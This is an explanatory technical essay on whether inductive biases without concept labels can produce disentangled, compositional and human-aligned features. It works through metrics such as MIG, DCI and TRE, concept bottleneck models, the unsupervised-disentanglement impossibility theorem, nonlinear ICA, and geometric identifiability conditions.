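# Can inductive biases alone produce human-aligned compositional features?

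## What are compositional, human-aligned features, and what counts as an inductive bias?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from that list. A feature is a single number in the list, a block of numbers, or a direction in the space of possible lists. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a feature corresponds to anything a person could name. Some researchers therefore build networks in which one feature stands for "red", another for "wing", and another for "pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung), and the network's decision follows from these features in a way that a person can read and correct. The usual way to get such features is to pay people to label every concept in the training data. Researchers hope to avoid that expense by finding an inductive bias, meaning a design of the network and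 its training, that produces the same features without those labels.

As a convenient test case, suppose a small program draws one coloured shape per image on a black background, and its settings are the shape and its colour, size and position. These settings are factors of variation, which are properties that vary across the data and help generate it. Most work in this field assumes that a modest number of hidden factors generates photographs of birds in much the same way, even though no such program produced them. A concept is a property that people recognise and name. Concepts and factors often coincide, and much of the difficulty comes from the cases where they don't.

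### Disentangled, compositional, human-aligned

A representation is disentangled when each feature depends on only one factor. For example, if only the colour changes, only one feature changes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) give this as the common intuition in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, and add that no formal definition is widely accepted yet.

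A representation is compositional when a fixed rule builds the code of a whole from the codes of its parts or properties. If the rule is addition, the code for a red square is the sum of the codes for "red" and "square". In *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) say the parts can be local pieces of an image, such as wings and beaks, or general properties, such as size and colour. They distinguish compositionality from locality, which means that a feature carries information specific to its own patch of the image.

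A feature is human-aligned when it corresponds to one human concept through a mapping simple enough for a person to follow.

"Disentangled", "compositional" and "human-aligned" do not all mean the same thing, as colour shows. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, tested networks on 200,000 computer-drawn images of a teapot. The program that drew the images set the teapot's red, green and blue intensities independently, each between 0 and 1. A network that recovered those intensities, one per feature, would be perfectly disentangled. But people who look at an orange teapot think of its hue, which depends on all three intensities at once. A hue feature would therefore match the human concept but count as entangled when measured against the three intensities.

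Compositionality can also be present without the other two properties, or absent when features are easy to name. Suppose a network has one on-off feature for each combination of colour and shape, such as red square or red circle. A person can easily name each feature, but the code for a red square shares nothing with the code for a red circle, and it can't be formed by adding a "red" code to a "square" code. Now suppose a representation has two numbers, where red adds 1 to both, and square adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. This code is compositional because it adds the contributions of colour and shape, but neither number stands for colour or shape alone. Disentanglement does bring compositionality in a modest sense, since the whole code is then the separate codes laid side by side, but it doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise the factors.

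### Interpretability as alignment with a person

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines interpretability relative to a person. Given the same image, the machine maps it to its own variables, and the person maps it to her own vocabulary of concepts. The machine's variables are interpretable if she can transfer the names of her concepts to them without a change of meaning. The paper pictures each concept as a knob. She turns the colour knob, watches the machine's variables, and tries to work out which one to call "colour".

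Machine features align with human concepts when the mapping from concepts to features meets two conditions. First, each feature must respond to one concept and stay the same when the others change, which Marconato and colleagues prove is equivalent to disentanglement. Second, the mapping must be simple, which in the basic case means monotonic. As the concept's value rises, the feature must on average only rise or only fall. Features can be reordered, rescaled or transformed by an increasing function and still meet both conditions. The second condition makes alignment strictly stronger than disentanglement. For example, a feature that depended only on size but was 0.7 for small shapes, 0.1 for medium ones and 0.4 for large ones would be disentangled but not aligned, because a person could not guess how it would change if a square became slightly larger.

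Requiring one number per concept is too strict for some concepts. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and Eastwood and Williams point out that a quantity on a circle does not fit into a single ordinary number. In their experiments, several features together tracked the teapot's compass direction, and some of them resembled sines and cosines. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues let a block of variables represent a block of concepts, provided that separate blocks do not mix and that a person can still simulate and reverse the mapping. This makes red, green and blue a hard case rather than a plain failure to represent hue, saturation and brightness. A textbook formula converts between the two sets of values, except for greys, which have no hue, but it is unclear who can run the formula in their head, though a screen designer perhaps can. Marconato and colleagues treat this kind of simplicity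 as partly a psychological matter, which user studies can assess.

The definition also makes interpretability depend on the audience. "Intraepithelial" helps a doctor but means nothing to most patients, and a colour-blind observer has no use for a distinction between wavelengths, even one that shaped the image. This makes it harder to learn human-aligned features without labels. A clever design might recover the factors behind the data because they leave traces in it, but the pixels reflect a person's vocabulary only where it overlaps with those factors.

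Even when features line up with the concepts, someone has to name them. A good inductive bias can reduce the number of demonstrations this takes. For a set of yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that aligned features need about one demonstration per concept, while features that mix the concepts may need one for every combination. With ten concepts, that is about ten demonstrations compared with as many as 1,024.

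A model's features don't strictly have to align perfectly with human concepts for people to understand its explanations. They need to match only for the values that appear in those explanations. For example, a classifier that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones needs its colour feature to match the human concept for red, but not for blue, which rarely appears in its explanations. Even with perfect alignment, people can misread a good explanation because they are inattentive or overloaded.

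### Putting numbers on it

The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy is the uncertainty at the start. To compute the score, take a factor such as colour and find its mutual information with every feature. Subtract the second-highest value from the highest and divide by the factor's entropy. Then average over the factors:

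MIG = average over factors k of [I(best feature; k) − I(runner-up; k)] / H(k)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. The result lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues used the gap, and not just the highest value, because a representation can smear a factor over several features that are each fairly informative. The gap then shrinks towards zero. In practice Locatello and colleagues estimate the quantities from 10,000 images, after sorting the values of each feature into 20 bins.

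The table shows four codes for a set of four equally frequent images: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Colour and shape each have an entropy of one bit. "Separate" uses one number for colour (red 1, blue 0) and another for shape (square 1, circle 0). "Rotated" uses the sum and difference of those two numbers. "Packed" stores twice the colour plus the shape in one number and leaves the other at zero. "Lookup" has an on-off feature for each combination of colour and shape.

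| | Separate | Rotated | Packed | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Red circle | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Blue square | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| MIG (high is good) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement (high is good) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TRE (low is good) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the rotated code, a first number of 2 means the shape is red, and 0 means it is blue. A value of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves the two colours equally likely. So the first number removes half a bit of uncertainty about colour on average. The second number also removes half a bit, since 1 means red, −1 means blue and 0 leaves the colours equally likely. The gap for colour is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The gap for shape is also 0, so MIG is 0, although the two numbers together determine the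 image completely.

MIG wrongly gives the packed code its maximum score, even though the code's one active number mixes colour and shape. That number carries a full bit about each, and the next most informative number carries nothing, so the gap that MIG measures is as large as it can be. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on disentangling sequences, describes the same failure and excludes such cases from its experiments.

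The packed code scores 0 on DCI disentanglement, a metric from Eastwood and Williams, because the metric is computed separately for each feature and the packed number matters as much for colour as for shape. For each factor, they train a regressor to predict the factor from the code and record how important each feature is to the prediction. They divide each feature's importances by their sum to get a distribution over factors, and the feature's score is one minus the entropy of that distribution, with the logarithm's base set to the number of factors. A feature that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The final score is the average over features, weighted by each feature's share of the total importance, so features that no prediction uses don't count. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness (whether a single feature captures a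 factor) and informativeness (how well the code predicts the factors).

The choice of regressor greatly affects the result. In the teapot experiment, the same code from principal component analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.29 with a linear regressor and 0.50 with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. The table is based on a random forest. Marconato and colleagues note that a top score with a linear regressor implies both of their conditions, no mixing and monotonicity. But a feature can meet both conditions without a top linear score, because it can rise steadily with a concept along a curve that no straight line fits.

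Neither score measures compositionality. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) introduced tree reconstruction error (TRE) to do this. The evaluator describes each input by its known properties, then chooses a distance measure and a rule for combining vectors, such as addition. An optimiser searches for one vector per property so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the network's codes. TRE is the average remaining distance, so it is zero when the rule holds exactly. The separate, rotated and packed codes are all sums of a colour part and a shape part, so they score 0. The lookup code scores 0.5 because even the best sums are that far from each image's code.

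The evaluator must fix the rule in advance. Andreas shows that if every input has its own description and any rule is allowed, a rule that lists the right answer for each pair always brings the error to zero. Low error is also weak evidence because trivial representations can achieve it. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described objects to a listener. Some pairs with high error generalised well. Pairs with more compositional messages lost less reward when they met unfamiliar objects, but they earned lower rewards overall, largely because many had settled on trivial schemes such as sending the same message every time. Sylvain and colleagues therefore divide the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes, to discount representations that decompose easily whatever the attributes.

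All of these scores require the true factors or properties of the test images, so computing MIG requires labels even for a network that learned without them. The scores also depend on which factors someone chose to list. For example, the teapot program uses red, green and blue as its color factors, so a perfect hue feature would get a poor DCI.

### The concept bottleneck and its price

The direct way to get human-aligned features is to train for them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this method its standard form. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts a short list of concepts from the input, then computes its answer from that list alone. Turning an ordinary network into a CBM involves resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty whenever a unit disagrees with its concept's label.

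Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two halves. Independent training fits them separately, with the true concept labels as input to the second half. Sequential training fits the concept half first, then the second half on its predictions. Joint training fits both at once, with a weight that sets how much concept errors count relative to answer errors. Joint training lets a concept feature shift towards whatever helps the answer, which is one way the feature can pick up information that isn't part of the concept (leakage).

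Human-aligned features are appealing because a person can correct them. If a model that grades knee x-rays wrongly detects a bone spur, a radiologist can overwrite that value and the model will recompute the grade. In simulations, correcting two of the model's ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Their other test was bird identification on CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has since become the standard benchmark for these models. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network trained without concept labels. Its concept predictions were wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 9.3% when Koh and colleagues used simple linear classifiers to read the same concepts out of the ordinary network. The ordinary network had still learned a good deal of concept information from species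 labels alone, but in a form that was harder to read out.

Caltech's bird dataset contains 11,788 images of 200 species and labels each image with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. That makes about 3.7 million annotations. The attributes fall into 28 groups, so one answer about belly colour settles fifteen attributes at once, but even one answer per group for each image requires some 330,000 answers. Each new domain needs its own annotations, and in medicine doctors have to provide them.

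The labels are also rough. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that a single crowd worker annotated each image. Because of the noise, Koh and colleagues replaced individual labels with a majority vote per species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They also dropped rare attributes, which *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) specifies as those present in fewer than 10 species, leaving 112. The concept labels in the standard benchmark are therefore a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, or 22,400 entries. Saralajew and colleagues found that the table agrees with the per-image annotations on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, partly because a bird's legs or tail may be hidden. When they trained classifiers on the millions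 of per-image annotations alone, without the pictures, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds, so the annotations are too noisy or too coarse to identify the species most of the time.

Labelling concepts is sometimes worth the effort. On the knee x-rays, a CBM matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training images, and Koh and colleagues observe that a doctor who is already looking at an image can label a few concepts with little extra effort. The case for doing without labels is strongest when there are many images but few experts to label them.

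### Kinds of bias and rungs of supervision

An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another. Every learner has such biases and needs them, because many representations fit the same images equally well. Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without biases on both the model and the data.

Architecture is the most visible kind of inductive bias. A network whose features each cover a small patch of the image favours local properties, and one with a separate block of numbers for each object favours describing the image object by object. The training objective is another kind, since a designer can add a penalty when features depend on one another statistically or when too many are active at once. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) describes one such penalty, on the "total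 correlation" of the features, as the inductive bias its baseline model relies on. The optimiser also matters because different procedures can reach different solutions to the same objective. Assumptions about how the data are generated, such as that colour and shape vary independently, are inductive biases too.

These kinds of bias need separate tests, because a result about one is weak evidence about another. When Locatello and colleagues compared six disentangling methods, they varied the penalty and its strength but kept the network architecture, the optimiser and the number of features constant, so their comparison concerns objectives. Designers also disagree about which preference leads to human concepts. Marconato and colleagues list linear decomposition, sparsity, features at right angles to one another, and resemblance to stored training examples. They call these alternatives mutually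 incompatible and find it unclear how sparsity or right angles are linked to interpretability.

Supervision comes in degrees. For the coloured shapes the rungs look like this:

| Supervision | What the learner gets besides the images |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Task labels | The final answer for each image ("goes in box A"), with no word on colour or shape |
| Weak, by comparison | Pairs that differ in one property, groups that share one, or judgements of similarity |
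| Weak, by example | Colour and shape labels for a small share of the images |
| Class-level concepts | One description per class, applied to all its images, as in the usual version of CUB |
| Machine-written concepts | Labels for every image from another model, which itself learned from human data |
| Full | A human label for every concept on every image |

The distinction between bias and supervision is less clear-cut than in the table. A programmer can train a network to give recoloured copies of an image the same code. This requires no labels, but it builds in the programmer's knowledge that colour is irrelevant. If a researcher trains fifty networks on unlabelled images and keeps the one with the highest MIG, the selection uses labels, because MIG is computed from the true factors. On a strict reading, "inductive biases alone" allows training on recoloured copies but not selecting networks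 by MIG.

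## Why can unlabelled data alone not settle which features are right?

Some quantities cannot be determined however much data is collected. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a coin. If a real coin lands heads with some fixed probability, enough tosses reveal that probability, so statisticians call it identifiable. A computer could simulate the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and reporting heads when the number is positive. The frequency of heads would then depend only on the ratio of the distribution's mean to its spread. The mean and spread are unidentifiable, because different values can produce the same data: a mean of 1 with a spread of 1 gives 84% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a spread of 2.

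The factors behind a set of images are like that mean and spread. A learner without labels has only the images, and many different sets of factors would produce exactly the same images.

### The theorem and its construction

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this for disentanglement. Their Theorem 1 concerns any two or more factors z₁, …, z_d that vary independently, so that their joint density is the product of their separate densities, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). For any such factors there is an infinite family of one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

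- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u. In words, a small change in any old factor changes every new coordinate. Locatello and colleagues call this complete entanglement.
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u. In words, the new coordinates have exactly the same joint distribution as the old factors.

The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, meaning the share of cases at or below its value. Whatever the factor's distribution, its percentile is uniform between 0 and 1. Call this function g.
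2. Replace each percentile with the number at that percentile of the standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call this function h.
3. Rotate the resulting point about the origin, by multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which returns the point to the original scales.

As a formula, f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))).

Only the rotation mixes the factors, since the other steps treat each coordinate separately. Rotating independent standard Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged because their density depends only on the distance from the origin, which makes their cloud of points round. Two uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square directly would give a diamond, whose coordinates depend on each other, and a learner restricted to independent features could reject them. Converting the factors to Gaussians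 before the rotation keeps the mixed coordinates independent, so the learner can't reject them on that basis.

Suppose a program draws a shape from two settings, its size and its horizontal position, each uniform between 0 and 1. Step 1 then changes nothing. With a rotation of 45 degrees anticlockwise, the other steps give these values:

| Size, position | As Gaussians | After rotation | New coordinates |
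|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | −0.91, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 0, 1.81 | 0.50, 0.97 |

The point in the middle does not move. Enlarging the shape from 0.5 to 0.9 without moving it raises both new coordinates to 0.82. If the enlarged shape then moves to the right, the first coordinate falls back to 0.50, the value it had for a medium-sized shape in the centre. The first coordinate therefore measures neither size nor position alone. Yet across all the images the two new coordinates are uniform and independent, just as size and position are.

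Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees also works, so the family is infinite. For more factors, Locatello and colleagues use the matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1. The first entry of v is √α and every other entry is √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), where d is the number of factors. Each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix without zeros.

Suppose a second drawing program takes the two new coordinates as its settings, converts them back into size and position, and calls the first program. If each program receives independent uniform settings, both draw the same images with the same frequencies. However, a representation that is disentangled with respect to the first program's settings is entangled with respect to the second's. An unsupervised method receives the same images in both cases and cannot adapt its answer, so it must be wrong about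 at least one of the programs.

A penalty on dependence between features can't favour either program, because each program's settings are independent of one another. Without labels, even an infinite supply of images would leave both programs equally plausible. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier converges on the right answer as labelled examples accumulate.

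### Independent components, linear and nonlinear

The problem is much older than deep learning. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, introduce it with two people who talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In matrix form, x = As, where x holds the recordings, A the weights and s the sources. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, treats this as a search for the linear transformation whose outputs depend on one another as little as possible.

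In this linear case, independence is almost enough. Hyvärinen and Oja take two uniform sources, which fill a square, and mix them as x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. The square becomes a parallelogram whose edges point along (2, 2) and (3, 1), the columns of A, so the shape of the data reveals the weights. The recordings are clearly dependent, because when x₁ is at its maximum, both sources must be at theirs, which fixes x₂.

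If both sources are Gaussian, rescaling the recordings to be uncorrelated with equal variance makes their cloud of points round, with no edges to show which rotation is right. Step 3 of the theorem's construction uses the same symmetry.

The sources can still be recovered, up to order and sign, if one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. After the rescaling, the only unknown is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so let A now stand for the rotation between the true sources and some candidate outputs. If the outputs are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of terms that each involve one output. Its mixed second derivatives are therefore zero, so the matrix A D Aᵀ is diagonal at every point, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities. A Gaussian's log density is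 a parabola, so its second derivative is constant. If every source is Gaussian, D is a multiple of the identity matrix and the condition holds for any rotation. For any non-Gaussian source, the second derivative varies. So if at most one source is Gaussian, there is a point where all the diagonal entries of D differ, and there A D Aᵀ can be diagonal only if A does no more than reorder the sources and flip their signs.

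The general version of this result, which doesn't need smooth densities, relies on a theorem Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. A wrong unmixing of non-Gaussian voices therefore always leaves some detectable dependence. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain unknown, but they rarely matter.

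Photographs, however, are not weighted sums of their factors. Moving a shape to the right, for example, doesn't add a fixed pattern to the pixels. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that when the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct families of them.

The core of the argument comes from a construction Darmois published in 1952. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and the percentile are then two independent components that together determine the original data. But we could equally have started with weight, or with any smooth combination of the two,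 and that quantity would then have counted as a component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it an "absurd case" that any observed variable could be one of the sources if independence is the only criterion.

The construction extends to more variables by replacing each new one with its percentile given all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) likens this to the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Excluding Gaussian sources doesn't solve the problem in the nonlinear case, because a further rescaling can give each component the same distribution as the true source. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction yields independent components even when the true sources were dependent. Perfectly independent features are therefore no evidence that a network has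 found the true factors.

### Is the theorem trivial?

Theorem 1 may have added little to this earlier work. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as "a slight variation" on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues introduced it with the words "perhaps unsurprisingly" and conceded that readers who know causal inference would recognise the pattern, in which infinitely many models could have generated any given data and no one can identify the true one from the data alone.

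In his dissertation, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello lists how the newer result differs from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result. The newer result allows noise, so the images need not be an exact function of the factors. The images and factors can also have different numbers of dimensions, whereas the older setting had as many recordings as sources. The factors can have any distribution with a density, as long as they are independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's function maps the data to the sources, while f maps one set of factors to another. The conceptual difference he stresses is that the older proof constructs alternative solutions, while the newer one shows that some alternatives are completely entangled with the original factors.

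That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem requires only that the derivatives not be zero, a condition that even a one-degree rotation meets. That rotation would move (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.90, 0.51), a change no user would notice. The theorem matters in practice because the same family includes the 45-degree rotation, and the data give no reason to prefer either rotation.

The objection is largely right mathematically, but the result addressed a real gap in practice. The leading disentangling methods of the time all tried to make features statistically independent, and both the old and new proofs show that independence is not enough. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that many popular models also assume Gaussian factors, so they have the rotation problem of the linear case as well as the nonlinear problem.

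Locatello recalls that the theorem was the starting point of the project, which originally aimed to find out which inductive bias was making disentanglement work and then build a better method on it. He and his co-authors trained more than 12,000 models in that search.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data from independent factors, but not one that works for the images people actually have. The 2020 commentary explains that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data, and that a suitable model might naturally learn the true factors instead of an entangled alternative.

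Locatello and colleagues argue that this requires a bias in the model and a matching one in the data. In the example above, a model biased towards short drawing programs would choose size and position, because the rival program contains that program plus a conversion step. This bias selects one solution out of infinitely many, but the solution is correct only if the images really came from the shorter program, and we can't confirm that from the images. A preference for short programs seems reasonable, but it is still an assumption, and a different preference would need its own justification.

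Fifty networks trained from different random starts can all learn the same wrong features if they share a bias, so consistent results don't show that the features are right. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency from correctness. It calls a representation statistically identifiable if training always leads to the same result, up to a simple transformation and a small error. The representation is structurally identifiable if that result also matches the hidden factors, which makes sense only if we assume such factors exist. The paper, which Locatello also co-authored, proves that the factors can be approximately recovered without labels under added assumptions about how they generate the data.

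The theorem is also limited to independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. A proof might use Darmois's construction to turn the dependent factors into independent percentiles, rotate those as before, and then reverse the construction.

The theorem also requires the factors to vary continuously, since it refers to derivatives. With two on-off factors, the problem is milder but remains. Suppose red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles are equally common. A feature that is on for red squares and blue circles, and off for the other two, is independent of shape and, together with shape, identifies every image. The frequencies alone give no reason to prefer colour to this feature.

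The older impossibility result also assumes that each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution. Video frames are not drawn independently, and their order can supply the missing constraints. Restricting the mixing function can also help. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), Hyvärinen and Pajunen themselves showed that two sources can be recovered up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles.

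### From true factors to human concepts

Even if such an assumption holds and a network recovers the factors, its features could still fail to match human concepts, partly because "recover" usually allows some distortion. In nonlinear problems, the features' order, their signs and any steadily increasing rescaling remain unknown at best. Those changes don't affect alignment as Marconato and colleagues define it. But Hyvärinen and colleagues note that some theorems guarantee less, and that in the simplest models of one kind, only the square of each factor can be recovered. If a factor is a shape's horizontal position, negative left of centre and positive right of it, its square can't distinguish left from right.

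Requiring features to be independent creates a different mismatch, because many human concepts are correlated. Height and weight are correlated, so a method that requires independent features can't return both. It might return height and weight-for-height, which paediatricians use, but most people would want weight. Wing and tail colour in birds pose the same problem, since species with black wings often have black tails. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) calls for a more principled notion of a factor than statistical independence, one that would also make the representation identifiable.

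Even a perfect definition of a factor would leave open which set of factors to use, by an argument much like the one behind Theorem 1. The orange teapot's pixels are the same for a viewer who thinks in hues and for one who thinks in red, green and blue intensities, so a method given only the images must produce the same features for both. To match the way each viewer thinks, the method also needs information about the viewer.

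## Which assumptions about the world make the factors recoverable without labels?

The impossibility theorem places no limits on the mixing function, which turns the hidden factors into an image. Limiting this function rules out alternative explanations of the data, and the right limits leave only the true factors, up to harmless changes such as rescaling. Researchers have proposed limits on the function's geometry, on how the parts of a scene may affect one another, and on the length of the description needed for the data. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) groups the geometric and interaction limits together because both concern how the data are generated and work for a broad range of factor distributions.

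### Distances and angles

The geometric conditions concern the Jacobian, a table of how fast each pixel in an image changes when each factor increases slightly. In a drawing program, the factors are the settings, and the table has one column per setting, with one number per pixel. Two columns are orthogonal (perpendicular) if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.

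Suppose the program draws a white bar of fixed height on black, with slightly blurred ends, and its settings are the bar's centre and half-width. Moving the centre to the right brightens the pixels at the right end and darkens those at the left. Increasing the half-width brightens both ends. The products of these two changes are positive at the right end and negative at the left, so they cancel when summed, and the two columns are orthogonal.

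A mixing function is a local isometry if it preserves small distances, which means that the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal and have length 1. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) proves that local isometry is enough to recover independent factors if they are not Gaussian. Two descriptions of the same images that both preserve distances can differ only by a rigid motion, such as a rotation. This reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one, where independent non-Gaussian factors can be recovered.

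The rotated solution in the impossibility theorem isn't a rigid motion, because converting to and from Gaussians stretches the space unevenly. If the program in the earlier example preserved distances, the theorem's two new settings would change the image of a large centred shape (size 0.9, position 0.5) in directions about 130 degrees apart instead of 90. Rotating size and position directly would keep the right angle, but the resulting coordinates would depend on each other. Requiring both right angles and independence therefore rules out both alternatives. But if the factors are Gaussian, a direct rotation meets both requirements and the method fails.

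The bar shows how much the result depends on the second test. Its left and right ends are also a valid pair of factors geometrically, since they affect different pixels by equal amounts. They are the centre and half-width rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. The method returns the centre and half-width if the program draws them independently from uniform distributions, and the ends if it draws those independently instead. A person can easily think in either pair, but the result depends on how someone generated the data, not on which pair a user has in mind.

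Horan and colleagues also tested the idea. A spectral method that explicitly optimised local isometry and non-Gaussianity consistently found the correct factors in many generated data sets. Baseline deep autoencoders, which compress an input into a few features and then rebuild it, did not, but biasing them towards local isometry improved their results.

But local isometry is a strict condition. If the bar's height also varies, moving a tall bar changes more pixels than moving a short one, so the length of the position column depends on the height. Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues introduced in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, keeps the right angles but lets the lengths vary. It takes its motivation from causal inference, where a common principle holds that the mechanisms of a system work autonomously. "Independence" here means that no mechanism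 is fine-tuned to another, as *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) explains, and not that the factors are statistically independent. The condition is

log |det J| = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖

where J is the Jacobian of the mixing function f and ∂f/∂sᵢ is the column for factor i. The left side is the logarithm of the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the columns. The right side is the logarithm of the volume that a rectangular box with the same edge lengths would have. The two are equal only if the edges are perpendicular. At an angle of 130 degrees, for example, the slanted shape has only about three quarters of the rectangle's area. A network can use the difference between the two sides as a training penalty.

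Gresele and colleagues showed that the condition eliminates certain spurious solutions, but they did not show that only one solution always remains. Later proofs of full recovery covered narrower classes of functions, such as conformal ones, which preserve all angles.

### When every combination can occur

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, June 2026) extends the proof to general mixing functions with orthogonal columns. One theorem covers independent factors, at most one of which may be Gaussian. The other allows correlated factors, provided that their values are bounded and every combination of values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. Every combination can still occur when one factor makes another 90% likely, but not when it determines the other exactly.

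They illustrate the need for this condition with a ball on a field. Its position could be described by Cartesian coordinates, x and y, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions pass the orthogonality test, because moving outwards is perpendicular to moving around the centre. But on a rectangular field, the ball can reach its greatest distance from the centre only in the direction of a corner, so some combinations of distance and direction are impossible. All combinations of x and y are possible, which favours the Cartesian description.

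On a round field, the Cartesian coordinates would fail because the ball can't be at the far right and the far end at once. But a spectator would be unlikely to switch concepts because of the field's shape.

The theorems also need a condition on joint variation. At any image, each candidate model has a set of perpendicular directions, one per factor, and one model's directions are related to another's by a rotation that may differ from image to image. Simon and colleagues require that any difference in the rotation also show up when the factors vary one at a time. Suppose the angle of the rotation is the product of two factors. If both start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the angle at zero, but changing both makes it nonzero. Simon and colleagues rule this out because the effect would come only from the two factors together.

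The proof for correlated factors runs as follows:

1. Rescale each factor so that the possible combinations fill a cube. Any smooth, invertible translation between two candidate models then takes faces of the cube to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
2. On a face, this forces one of the first model's directions to match one of the second's. An edge belongs to all but one of the pairs of opposite faces, so there all but one of the directions match, and the last must match too because it is perpendicular to the others.
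3. At a corner, all the edges that meet there have the same matching. Varying one factor at a time therefore changes nothing, and by the joint-variation condition, varying several together changes nothing either.
4. The functions are real-analytic, which means that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere. The directions therefore match throughout the cube, and the models can differ only in the order and scale of their factors.

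The paper's abstract attributes the result to orthogonality and the presence of all combinations, but step 3 of the argument also needs the joint-variation condition. Simon and colleagues say this is a condition on each individual model, but they state it for pairs of models, so a researcher who fully knew the true drawing program would still have to decide which rival models to allow. The argument also starts from an image at a corner, where every factor is at an extreme, and such images are often the rarest in a real data set.

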